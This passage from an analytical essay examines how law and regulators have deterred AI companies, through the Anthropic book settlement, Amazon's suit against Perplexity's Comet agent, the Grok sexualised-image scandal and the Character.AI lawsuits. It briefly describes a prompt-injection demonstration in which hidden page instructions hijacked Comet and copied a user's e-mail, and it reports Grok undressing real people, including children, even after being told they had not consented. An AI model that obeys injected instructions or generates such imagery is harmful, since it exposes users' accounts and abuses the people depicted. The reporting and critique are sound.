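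In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training AI on books was fair use, so it didn't require the authors' permission. He also allowed Anthropic to buy printed books and scan them. But he held that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not fair use, which left damages for a jury to decide. A jury could have awarded up to $150,000 a title for wilful infringement, or about $72 billion in all. Settling for $1.5 billion was worthwhile even if the chance of that award was only 3%.

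The settlement was large for a copyright case, but it was only 0.8% of Anthropic's value, which investors had put at $183 billion a few days earlier. That share is much closer to what repeat offenders paid in Lund and Sarin's study than to the 20% that one-time offenders paid on average. The settlement also came more than four years after the first downloads, and by then Anthropic had built a business that could afford it.

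There is some evidence that the law changed how Anthropic acquired books. According to Alsup's ruling, the company became less keen to train on pirated copies "for legal reasons", although it kept them. In early 2024 it hired a former manager of Google's book-scanning project to obtain books in other ways, and then bought and scanned millions. The authors didn't sue until August 2024, so neither their lawsuit nor the settlement can have caused that change. Earlier lawsuits against other AI developers may have contributed, which would be general deterrence. But a company might also prefer bought books because they are complete and better catalogued.

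Other developers could draw from the case the fairly narrow lesson that they should buy one copy of a book before training on it. Alsup's ruling created no penalty for ignoring a robots.txt file on a public website. OpenAI withdrew its commitment on ChatGPT-User three months after the settlement, and TollBit recorded its highest rate of bypassed requests in the same quarter.

Licensing deals are weaker evidence of deterrence than they appear. Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023, and argue that blocking gave publishers leverage by making content scarce. Their argument is plausible, but they don't compare publishers that blocked with those that didn't, and Cloudflare sells the blocking. An AI company may sign a deal because it fears a lawsuit, because a block has cut it off, or because it wants reliable access to good material and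 would have paid anyway.

Liu and colleagues found that 484 popular sites dropped their restrictions on GPTBot between August 2023 and October 2024. Many of these sites were owned by publishers that had announced deals with OpenAI, and for those publishers the restrictions seem to have been partly a bargaining tactic. Better evidence of deterrence would be a developer that stopped taking pages from sites it had not paid, including sites too small to sue.

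## Amazon and Perplexity: five warnings, a block, and a court that sided with the warned company

From November 2024, Amazon warned Perplexity at least five times to keep its AI shopping agent out of Amazon's online store, blocked the agent, and finally sued. Few website owners can afford to do all that. Perplexity carried on, and in August 2026 an appeals court decided that it probably hadn't broken either of the laws Amazon was suing under.

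### A year of warnings

The first warning was about Buy with Pro, a feature that let Perplexity's paying subscribers buy from Amazon through Perplexity. Perplexity placed the orders from a few Amazon accounts it managed. Amazon's lawyer Kaba wrote in *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025) that Perplexity had agreed to stop, and to keep AI agents out of the store until the two companies settled terms.

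In July 2025 Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent called the Assistant, which shops through the customer's own Amazon account. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* gives the dates from Amazon's complaint:

| Date | Amazon | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| November 19, 2024 | Objects to Buy with Pro | Agrees to stop |
| July 9, 2025 | | Launches Comet for subscribers paying $200 a month |
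| August 4 | Tells the chief business officer that Comet's agent may not enter the store | Replies that Comet isn't "agentic" |
| August 19 | Blocks the agent from customers' accounts | Releases an update within 24 hours that gets past the block |
| September 12 and 29 | Complains to the chief executive | Doesn't deny the conduct, and carries on |
| October 2 | | Makes Comet free to everyone |
| October 31 | Sends a cease-and-desist letter with a deadline of November 3 | Carries on |
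| November 4 | Sues | Publishes a blog post, "Bullying is Not Innovation" |

This is mostly Amazon's version of private conversations, and Perplexity might describe them differently.

The block was hard to build because Comet identified itself to websites as Google Chrome, as some crawlers do. Amazon's engineers had to study network traffic to tell the agent from ordinary customers, and they had to start again after the update. Amazon took about two weeks from its August complaint to put up the block, and by Amazon's account, Perplexity got past it in a day.

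### Disguise, security and advertising

Amazon wanted Comet to identify its agent in the user-agent string, a short text that identifies a browser to a website. Amazon could then have monitored or blocked the agent. In a public statement, Amazon compared Comet to a food delivery app, which it said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

Amazon also argued that Comet put customers' data at risk. In an attack known as prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, and an AI agent that reads the page may follow them. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, an analysis by a former Mozilla engineer, describes a demonstration by Brave, which makes a competing browser. In it, a user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page, and hidden instructions on the page let the attacker take over the user's Perplexity account and copy e-mail.

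Perplexity replied that customers have a right to use software that helps them shop, and that their passwords stay on their devices. It accused Amazon of protecting its advertising income, which was $17.7 billion in the third quarter of 2025. An agent can skip the sponsored products that a human shopper has to scroll past. Perplexity later told the appeals court that Amazon also wanted to promote its own AI tools (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

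The accusation that Perplexity disguised its agent is weaker than it sounds, because the browsers Vivaldi and Brave also use Chrome's identifier much of the time. Educated Guesswork points out that they do this because many websites work badly with browsers they don't recognise. But Amazon had asked Perplexity to identify the agent, and Perplexity surely knew that doing so would get it blocked. The security risk is real, though Educated Guesswork doubts that it is worse for Amazon than ordinary browser flaws or credit card fraud. Amazon may well have cared about both its customers' safety and its advertising.

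### Who enters the store

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. A company can sue under it after losing at least $5,000 in a year, and Amazon's engineering costs easily exceeded that. California has a similar law. The case depended on who accesses Amazon's computers when Comet is used to shop there.

Suppose a customer asks Comet to find batteries on Amazon. The browser, running on the customer's computer, requests a page from Amazon. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which reply with an instruction, such as where to click. The browser then sends the next request to Amazon. Perplexity's servers direct the browser but never contact Amazon's servers. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), the appeals court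 found that this description fitted both companies' accounts, so the dispute was about how the law should classify these steps.

District Judge Maxine Chesney treated the case as a question of permission. The customer had allowed the agent in, but Amazon hadn't. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision about a company that kept using Facebook accounts, with their owners' consent, after Facebook told it to stop. The appeals court held that the users' consent was no longer enough once Facebook had withdrawn its own.

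On March 9, 2026, Chesney issued a preliminary injunction that barred Comet's agents from the password-protected parts of Amazon's site and ordered Perplexity to destroy the customer data it had obtained there (PPC Land, 2026). She found the question close, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. She delayed the order seven days so Perplexity could ask for a longer pause, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, granted one before the order took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

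On August 4, three Ninth Circuit judges vacated the injunction. They began one step earlier than Chesney, by asking whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all. The law punishes the person who accesses a computer, which means the person who enters it. The judges held that the Assistant is a tool and that the customer using it is the one who enters Amazon's site. *Power Ventures* didn't settle the matter, because that court had mostly discussed authorisation and had assumed access without much analysis.

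The judges also noted that the same law carries criminal penalties, so courts should resolve its ambiguities in the defendant's favour. On Amazon's reading, customers who helped Perplexity gain access might have committed a crime. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) adds that the judges thought Amazon's evidence of harm was weak. Amazon had complained that the Assistant might not choose the best price, but the judges expected a customer to blame the Assistant for that.

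Amazon made a good reply when it asked for a rehearing. A customer may say only "order paper towels", and Perplexity's software then chooses Amazon, logs in and clicks through the pages (MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). Since the customer never chose Amazon, it's odd to say that the customer entered its store.

But it's hard to find a better test. Amazon's lawyer argued that Perplexity must be doing the shopping, because the agent stops working when its connection to Perplexity is cut. Educated Guesswork answers that Perplexity could ship a smaller model that runs entirely on the customer's computer, and Amazon would probably be no happier. A company could also send its own commands through a customer's browser for purposes unknown to the customer. So the origin of the traffic is a poor guide to who is in control. The ruling is a sensible reading of a law against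 hacking, but it would be a bad general rule for deciding who is responsible for an AI agent.

### What the ruling left open

The judges decided only what "access" means under the two computer-crime laws, for the Assistant as the evidence described it. They wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The result might be different for an agent with more autonomy, or one whose developer's servers contact the website directly. In a footnote, they added that Amazon can still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service.

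Both of Amazon's claims also survive for now. The judges decided only who would probably win, so the case went back to the district court, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* stresses. Amazon would need new evidence that Perplexity itself gains access. The complaint's separate count of computer fraud under the federal law faces the same obstacle, because it also alleges access by Perplexity.

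Amazon may do better with a different kind of claim, such as breach of contract or interference with its property. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, points to hiQ, a company that collected public data from LinkedIn. HiQ won in the Ninth Circuit in 2022 under the same anti-hacking law. The district court then found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction. A contract claim could be harder for Amazon if only its customers have agreed to its terms. Amazon won't want to sue them, though it could threaten to close their accounts.

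Amazon asked for a rehearing before eleven judges. A software industry association supported the request, arguing that the ruling left "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court denied the request on September 10, 2026, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

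Meanwhile, Wilson Sonsini advised developers to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the websites their agents use. A developer can follow that advice without giving website owners any more say over its agent.

### Defiance or a correct legal judgment

A private company's demand is poor evidence of what the law requires. It can have legal effect when the recipient needs the company's permission, just as a guest must leave when the householder says so. In *Power Ventures*, the court gave Facebook's letter that effect. But Amazon and Perplexity disagreed about whether Perplexity needed Amazon's permission, and a fifth letter was no better evidence on that point than the first.

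Unlike a demand, a promise can create a duty. If Perplexity did agree in 2024 to keep its agents out of Amazon's store until the companies had settled terms, it broke that promise by letting Comet's agent in, even if it didn't violate the anti-hacking law. That would not show that the agreement was an enforceable contract.

In the autumn of 2025, *Power Ventures* favoured Amazon, but no court had applied it to an AI agent, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes. The Supreme Court had since read the anti-hacking law narrowly, and a district court had found that a browser extension collecting data already on users' computers did not access Facebook's servers. Perplexity therefore had an arguable case, though a cautious lawyer would probably have expected it to lose in the district court.

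The observer could then have asked whether Perplexity gave reasons and sought a ruling, as a company that sincerely disagreed would. According to Amazon, Perplexity denied that Comet was agentic, which contradicted its own marketing, and its chief executive offered no legitimate justification. Perplexity could have asked a court to declare Comet lawful, but it waited for Amazon to sue. This suggests that Perplexity was avoiding the question in August and September.

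The update that got past the block shows that Perplexity knew what Amazon wanted, but Perplexity may still have thought Amazon had no right to it. Perplexity made Comet free three days after the September 29 warning, which fits Barry and Pollman's description of a regulatory entrepreneur, who grows before the law catches up. But millions of people had already joined the waiting list, so the release may have had nothing to do with Amazon.

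Perplexity's decision to carry on is also weak evidence of its motives, because a company that cared only about penalties would have done the same. Amazon put its damages at "well in excess of $260,000", a small sum for a company that later asked for a $1 billion bond based on its market value. The injunction was a much greater threat. Perplexity appealed the next day and asked for a pause, as a law-abiding company would. It got the pause, so it is unknown whether it would have obeyed the injunction.

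On this evidence, Perplexity had a respectable legal position but gave little sign of relying on it until Amazon threatened to sue. Its court victory doesn't prove that it had worked out the argument beforehand. A legal opinion written before the August update would be much better evidence that it had.

### What obedience would have cost

Over-deterrence happens when the fear of a penalty stops conduct that is lawful or does more good than harm. It is most likely when the law is unclear and the penalty is large. Suppose a developer has a feature worth $10 million and thinks there is a 30% chance that a court will find it unlawful. If the penalty is $1 million, the expected cost is $300,000, and the developer keeps the feature. If the penalty is $50 million, the expected cost is $15 million, and the developer withdraws a feature that is probably legal.

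If Perplexity had obeyed in August 2025, customers would have lost a tool that some of them preferred to Amazon's own pages, and the Ninth Circuit wouldn't have had this case to decide. Other developers would have learned to treat a letter from a large enough company as law. The injunction could have done similar damage, because without the pause it would have kept Comet's agent out of customers' accounts for about twenty weeks before the appeals court threw it out. Chesney had not required Amazon to post a bond, so no money would have been set aside to compensate Perplexity.

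The effects could have spread well beyond shopping. Educated Guesswork observes that a website could ban ad blockers in its terms and then use Amazon's reasoning to sue the maker of a browser with one built in. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which supported Perplexity in court, argued that a broad reading of the law would also threaten journalists and researchers who study online platforms. The EFF, a digital-rights group that also supported Perplexity, reports that developers who merely build tools for using websites often ask it about their risk under the anti-hacking law.

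Website owners still need some power to refuse visitors. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman accepts that they need it to fend off hostile attacks, but expects them to claim more power than they need. If the security evidence against Comet had been stronger, the months of litigation would have been dangerous for customers.

Whether a company should stop during a dispute ought to depend on who would be hurt if it is wrong, and whether money could repair the harm. Damages can cover Amazon's engineering costs and lost advertising, and the customers had at least chosen to use Comet. A company has a much weaker case for continuing until a court rules when its product harms people who never agreed to use it.

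## Grok's sexualised images: many regulators, partial fixes and slow penalties

Grok's image editor harmed people who had never agreed to use it. Grok is a chatbot built by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and offered on his social network, X. At the end of 2025, X began letting users alter other people's photographs with Grok, and many asked it to undress women and, in some cases, children. The companies restricted the editor within about two weeks, but later tests still produced sexualised images of real people. In early December 2026, the British and European investigations were still open, and the first American states had only just sued.

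### Sixteen days to a restriction

The European Commission, which enforces the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) against the largest online platforms, had asked X about Grok before X released the editor. According to IT-Online, a technology news site, the Commission sent X a request for information about Grok on September 19, 2025, and fined X €120 million on December 5 in an older DSA case. X released the editor 24 days after the fine.

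The DSA also requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their own services. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Internal documents suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. It seems more likely that the company gave the danger little thought than that it weighed a penalty against the gain. But X may also have left Grok out deliberately because it judged that the law didn't cover it, a judgement Vergnolle argues was wrong.

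The Independent dates the editor's launch to December 29. Musk at first responded with humorous emojis, according to Reuters' *UK presses on with Grok deepfake probe despite Musk's climbdown*. X's safety account put the responsibility on users, warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, as Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reported.

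Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, contacted X a week after the launch, and other governments soon followed:

| Date | Who acted | What could follow | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 5, 2026 | Ofcom tells X to explain itself by January 9 | A formal investigation | Limited the editor to paying users by January 9 |
| January 12 | Ofcom opens an investigation | A fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater; a court order blocking X | Restricted edits of real people on January 14 |
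| January 14 | California's governor and attorney general demand answers | A state lawsuit | Announced the same restrictions late that day |
| January 15 | The Philippines moves to block Grok | Loss of users there | Restrictions already in place |
| January 16 | California sends xAI a cease-and-desist letter | A civil or criminal case | Restrictions already in place |
| January 26 | The European Commission opens an investigation | A fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover; interim measures | Restrictions already in place |
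| November 23 | Virginia and Oregon sue | A penalty for each wilful violation; court orders | Said they had tightened their safeguards |

X met Ofcom's deadline, according to Ofcom (2026), but the paywall was a weak response because it limited who could ask for an edit, not which edits Grok would make. *Millions of Sexualized Images on X in Days, New Estimates Suggest* (2026), a summary of New York Times reporting, reports that the flow of images slowed after the paywall but didn't stop.

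The January 14 restrictions went further. The Grok account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, whoever asked. xAI also blocked users by location from generating images of people in revealing clothing in "jurisdictions where it's illegal". According to Reuters, xAI didn't name those jurisdictions.

California sent its letter two days later, demanding that xAI stop creating sexually explicit images of people without their consent, or helping others to create them, and stop producing sexual images of children. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) cites civil and criminal laws and gives the company five days to confirm what it was doing. Unlike Amazon's letters to Perplexity, this one came from a state's chief law enforcement officer and concerned conduct that hardly anybody defends.

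### Three million images

The best-known estimate of the harm comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok generated between December 29 and January 9, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. An AI-assisted analysis classified 12,995 of them as sexualised, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports. CCDH then applied that share to the total:

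12,995 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million

The same method gave an estimate of 23,338 sexualised images of children, which implies about 101 in the sample. The random sample was large enough that chance could put the main figure off by only about 30,000 either way. The figure for children is less precise, and allowing for chance alone, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

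The count depends more on how the analysis classified images than on chance. The New York Times (2026) separately and conservatively estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. CCDH's figure of 65% also includes men and children, so the two estimates are compatible. But CCDH cautioned that it had not examined the prompts or the original photographs and had not determined whether anyone consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some of the three million images may show imaginary people, or users who altered pictures of themselves, so the figure is not a count of victims or crimes.

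Even so, regulators seldom get data this good about an AI product. Outsiders could count the images because Grok posted them on a public network. Images made in private chats can't be counted this way, so the abuse would be much harder to measure if it moved off X. CCDH's sample also ends before the January 14 restrictions, so it can't show how much they achieved.

### What the restrictions missed

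Other evidence shows that the restrictions were incomplete. Engadget reported that the standalone Grok app was still undressing real people after X had restricted its own version. Reuters found that Grok would make sexualised images even when users told it that the people in them had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, WIRED found that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that xAI removed the links WIRED had found.

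None of these tests shows how often the safeguards failed. A tester who gets a few bad images can't tell whether Grok now refuses half of such requests or nearly all of them. The difference matters, but Grok has so many users that even a good safeguard would leave a lot of harm. If the restrictions had stopped 95% of the sexualised images in CCDH's estimate, about 150,000 would still have appeared in eleven days.

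The difference in restrictions between X and the standalone app also matches a gap in British law. The Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with one another, searches the web or produces pornography, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. On February 3, Ofcom decided that xAI fell outside its jurisdiction in the investigation of X, as Digital Policy Alert records. X, as the deployer, therefore had to answer for what appeared on its network, while xAI, the tool's developer, did not. The companies had chosen their restrictions before that decision, so they may have started with publicly visible images.

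The company says users deliberately got around its safeguards. When Virginia and Oregon sued, X's safety team said that both services ban sexual material about children and explicit pictures of real people who haven't agreed to them. The team added that the company had tightened its protections and works with law enforcement, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*.

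Reuters' testers told Grok outright that the subjects hadn't consented, although other users surely did try to trick it, and no image generator stops everyone who does. According to California's attorney general, xAI had advertised a "spicy mode" for explicit content. Musk wrote on January 14 that, with adult content switched on, Grok was supposed to allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults but not of real ones. A company that sells nudity on those terms needs a reliable way to recognise real people, and Virginia says its investigators were still getting inconsistent results shortly before the state sued.

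### What counts as one violation

The size of any penalty in Virginia and Oregon will depend heavily on how the courts count. The defendants include SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which now owns X and xAI. Both states rely on consumer protection laws and allege that the companies misled people about Grok's safeguards. Oregon also argues that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice. According to Popular AI, the maximum is $2,500 for each wilful violation in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon, which would give:

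| Wilful violations found | Maximum in Virginia | Maximum in Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $25,000 | $250,000 |
| 1,000 | $2.5 million | $25 million |
| 100,000 | $250 million | $2.5 billion |

A court might find ten violations if it counted each misleading public statement once, and 100,000 if it counted every customer who saw one. Oregon wants the court to count each misrepresentation, omission or unconscionable tactic separately, rather than each image, so the millions of images in CCDH's estimate won't necessarily increase the penalty.

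This makes it very hard for a company to work out an expected penalty in advance. A cautious company might assume the worst and hold a product back, while an optimistic one can assume the court will count statements, which would make the penalty too small to matter. If the courts choose a low count, the other remedies will probably matter more. Both states want the companies to give up their gains from any violations, and want court orders that could force changes to the product.

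The company told investors in an October securities filing that Virginia was considering legal action (Stanciuc, 2026, *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*). The filing shows that the company was tracking the legal risk about nine months after the launch, but not whether anyone had estimated the cost beforehand.

British and European regulators can fine a company for a single failure to take proper precautions, without counting each violation. The fine can reach 10% of worldwide revenue under the Online Safety Act. The DSA's limit is 6% of turnover (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). But the regulators have to show that the precautions were inadequate, which takes longer than showing that a bad image exists.

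### A pornography site that complied before its fine

On September 4, 2026, Ofcom (2026) announced a penalty under the headline "Porn site deploys age checks as Ofcom fines it £730,000". The site, Xgroovy, had stopped breaking the age-check rule in November 2025, about ten months before the fine, so the case does not show that the fine worked where months of investigating X had not.

According to Ofcom's *Investigation into the provider of Xgroovy[dot]com's compliance* (2025), the duty to check visitors' ages began on July 25, 2025, and Ofcom opened its investigation on September 10. The breach ended about two months later. Ofcom issued a provisional decision in June 2026 and the final one in September. The site later blocked British visitors.

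Of the penalty, £700,000 was for the missing age checks and £30,000 was for ignoring a formal request for information. Ofcom first sent the request in September 2025, then reissued it in March 2026 to updated contact details that Xgroovy itself had supplied. The first request may never have reached the right person, but that doesn't excuse ignoring the second. Xgroovy changed its product but went on ignoring Ofcom's letters. Ofcom added £200 for each day without an answer, for up to two months, which comes to only about £12,000.

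Other sites also complied before they paid. Youngtek Solutions, which runs four adult sites, was in breach until September 22, 2025, and received a £600,000 penalty in May 2026, according to Ofcom (2026). The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) compared Kick, which added age checks before its case ended and paid £800,000, with 8579 LLC, which still hadn't complied and paid £1.35 million. 8579 LLC also ran more sites, so compliance can't explain the whole difference. Still, if companies expect a discount for complying during an investigation, the prospect of a fine can change their conduct long before they pay one.

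Fines on other sites may also have helped. In the month that Xgroovy's breach ended, Ofcom (2025) imposed a £50,000 fine on a nudification site, which uses AI to undress people in photographs, and began investigating 20 more pornography services. That fine was for missing age checks, not for the images. By January 2026 Ofcom had investigated more than 90 platforms, so a pornography site had good reason to expect Ofcom's attention.

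### Speed, size or a clearer duty

Speed doesn't explain why Xgroovy seems to have complied more fully than X. X made its first change within days of hearing from Ofcom, whereas Xgroovy took about two months. Ofcom's two investigations have also moved at a fairly similar pace, though the X case is somewhat behind. Ofcom issued a provisional decision against Xgroovy after about nine months and fined it after almost twelve. By early December, the investigation of X had lasted almost eleven months without a provisional decision.

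A platform's size probably affects how it responds to a regulator, mostly because it limits what the regulator is willing to do. Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers block a site, but it described that power as "a significant regulatory intervention" because of the effect on people in Britain. Blocking X would affect far more of them than blocking Xgroovy. X can also afford a longer legal fight. But size alone doesn't explain why X has responded very differently to different demands from Ofcom.

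During its investigation, Ofcom found that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age. X fixed this immediately, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). The fault wasn't directly related to the reports about Grok. In May, X had also promised to review reports of illegal hate and terrorist content faster. Its first quarterly figures showed that it had met its targets, but Ofcom was still worried about how well X dealt with that content.

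Both sides could tell whether X had met these demands, because an age check can be tested and a response time can be measured. For Grok's images, however, X has to take "proportionate measures" to keep people from encountering illegal content, and Ofcom has to decide whether it did enough. In February and March 2026, Ofcom's researchers tested X and Grok using their own accounts and devices. In October, Ofcom dropped its work on children's access to pornography, at least for now, to concentrate on illegal content.

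The clarity of the duty therefore seems the best of the three explanations, though the demands that X found easy to meet may also have been inexpensive. Closing a hole in an age check costs X very little, while a strict filter on Grok could annoy customers who pay for permissive images. Xgroovy's case supports the clarity explanation, because the site introduced age checks even though they probably drive away many of a pornography site's visitors.

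Regulators should turn vague duties into requirements they can test. Ofcom could require that Grok refuse, say, 99.9% of a fixed set of requests to undress real people, and could repeat the test whenever Grok changes. Ofcom would need to keep some of the requests secret, because X might otherwise train Grok to pass that particular set.

### What the companies were responding to

X and xAI restricted the image editor before anyone had fined them over the images. The companies might have feared a penalty, a block or more bad publicity, or their staff might have been shocked by what users were doing. These pressures all arrived within about two weeks, so it is impossible to tell from the dates alone which of them led to the restrictions.

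The location-based restriction suggests that xAI was responding to legal risk. Bad publicity crosses borders, so a company that cared only about its image would have little reason to vary its restrictions according to each country's laws. The ban on putting real people in revealing clothing applied everywhere on X, which is equally consistent with a response to legal risk or to bad publicity.

The threat of being blocked in an entire country may have mattered more than the threat of a fine, for the same reason that loss of licence sits at the top of the enforcement pyramid. Reuters reported that a growing number of countries were imposing bans or demanding safeguards. But the Philippines, the only country it named as blocking Grok, acted the day after the restrictions, so its decision can't have caused them, though it may have helped keep them in place.

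WIRED's June report is closer to a test of publicity alone, although the investigations were still open. xAI responded by removing the links WIRED had found, but it still offered the tool. French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites. If they are right, press criticism was partly a benefit to the company. The people in Grok's images also lacked the leverage over X that unions had over employers in Johnson's study of press releases, at least until governments took up their case.

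X launched the editor less than a month after the Commission fined it €120 million, so the one penalty it had already received doesn't seem to have made it careful. This is weak evidence against fines in general, because that fine concerned other duties and X's engineers had probably been working on the editor before it was imposed. But it suggests that a fine for one breach of the DSA won't necessarily lead a company to check its next product against the rest of the law.

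### Pressure from Washington and a new European ban

European regulators have had to consider the American government as well as the companies. When the Commission opened its Grok investigation, Bloomberg's *Musk's X Probed by EU Over Grok's Spread of Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) said the move risked "another wave of criticism from the White House". Vergnolle describes intense pressure from the US administration to scale back DSA enforcement, and worries that if the Commission can't act on child sexual abuse material, it will struggle with more contested content.

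The Commission had still not decided the case in early December, more than ten months after opening it. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) sets out the charge that X may have failed to assess and reduce the risks of adding Grok, and may not have sent the Commission a risk report beforehand. The Commission could impose interim measures while it investigates, according to JURIST's *EU launches probe into sexual deepfakes on X*.

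The Commission is slow regardless of pressure from Washington. It opened a case against Meta in April 2024 and reached preliminary findings on scam advertisements only on December 3, 2026. It also still pursues American companies. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026) describes preliminary findings issued against Meta in that period over young children's access to Facebook and Instagram. The fine it mentions was €200 million against the shopping site Temu, which isn't American. Whether the Commission fines X again will be a better test of the effect of American pressure.

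In Britain, Ofcom seems to have expected similar objections from abroad. When it announced its investigation, it said it was "not a censor" and that British law doesn't require platforms to restrict what people in other countries see. Ministers wanted the regulator to move faster. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said in January that the investigation must not take "months and months".

The Virginia and Oregon suits are harder to dismiss as foreign interference because American officials brought them in American courts, under laws much older than Grok. Politics may still affect how people see them, because both attorneys general are Democrats, according to AP's *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026).

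Governments have also responded with new rules. In September, Ofcom (2026) told technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. An EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect in the first week of December. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs more rules when it hasn't enforced those it has. She is right that a ban won't help if nobody enforces it. Still, a ban on a particular kind of tool is a much clearer duty than an instruction to manage "systemic risks", which X could argue about for years. X would find it harder to dispute a breach of the ban if a regulator can upload a clothed photograph and get back a naked one, though it may still claim that a general image editor isn't a nudification tool.

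## Character.AI: lawsuits over harm to minors, and a company that could not pay

Character Technologies, unlike the company that states are suing over Grok, could not have paid a large court award. It runs Character.AI, where people chat with invented companions and AI versions of celebrities and fictional characters. Families began suing it in 2024, alleging that its chatbots had harmed their children, two of whom died by suicide. The company tightened its rules for minors over the following year. It agreed to settle several of the cases in January 2026 and filed for bankruptcy that October, and no court has decided whether the families were right.

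### Warnings before the first lawsuit

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas built a chatbot while working at Google, which refused to release it. They left in 2021 to start Character.AI, according to *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026). The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that they knew about Google's safety concerns and launched a similar product anyway. The complaint's dates don't fit together, because it describes the founders leaving after a controversy at Google in June 2022 but also says they founded the company in 2021.

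Kentucky quotes an interview that is better evidence of what Shazeer was thinking. Asked in April 2023 why Google hadn't released its chatbot, he guessed that it was a matter of "how much you're risking versus how much you have to gain". He said a start-up could move faster. His reasoning is very close to Becker's model, but the interview doesn't show that he had considered the risk to children in particular.

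Regulators had also given the industry a public warning. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika, an older companion chatbot, to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because it didn't check ages. Character.AI released its mobile app that May. Kentucky alleges that the app accepted whatever birth date a user typed until late 2025. In September 2023, 54 attorneys general wrote to Congress about AI and the exploitation of children, but the letter didn't require anything of the company.

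Other warnings went to the company's help centre. Kentucky alleges that when a user reported a problem in March 2025, the company replied with an automated message promising to look into it. Complaints handled like that may never reach anyone who can change the product, whereas a lawsuit against the company and its founders is much harder to overlook.

### What changed after each lawsuit

Kentucky's complaint gives dates for the main changes, which can be set beside the lawsuits that came before them:

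| Legal event | Change to the product | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| October 22, 2024: Megan Garcia sues over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer | October 22: announces a pop-up with a suicide helpline, models less likely to show minors suggestive content, and a notice after an hour's use | Same day |
| December 9, 2024: two families sue in Texas | December 12: limits minors to characters its staff have reviewed | 3 days |
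| The same Texas suit | March 25, 2025: lets parents see how long a child spends with each character | 15 weeks |
| September 15–16, 2025: three more families sue | October 29: announces an end to open-ended chat for under-18s by November 25 | 6 weeks to the announcement, 10 to the deadline |

The two shortest lags probably make the company look more responsive than it was. It could hardly have built new safeguards on the day Garcia sued, so it must have been working on them already, perhaps because it expected the case. The March change may have had little to do with the Texas suit.

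The ban on open-ended chat, meaning free conversation with a character, was a far bigger step than a pop-up, which cost the company almost nothing. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), citing a court notice by state attorneys general, reports that about 2.1 million of the company's 21.6 million American accounts belonged to people who had given an age under 18, so the ban restricted roughly a tenth of those accounts.

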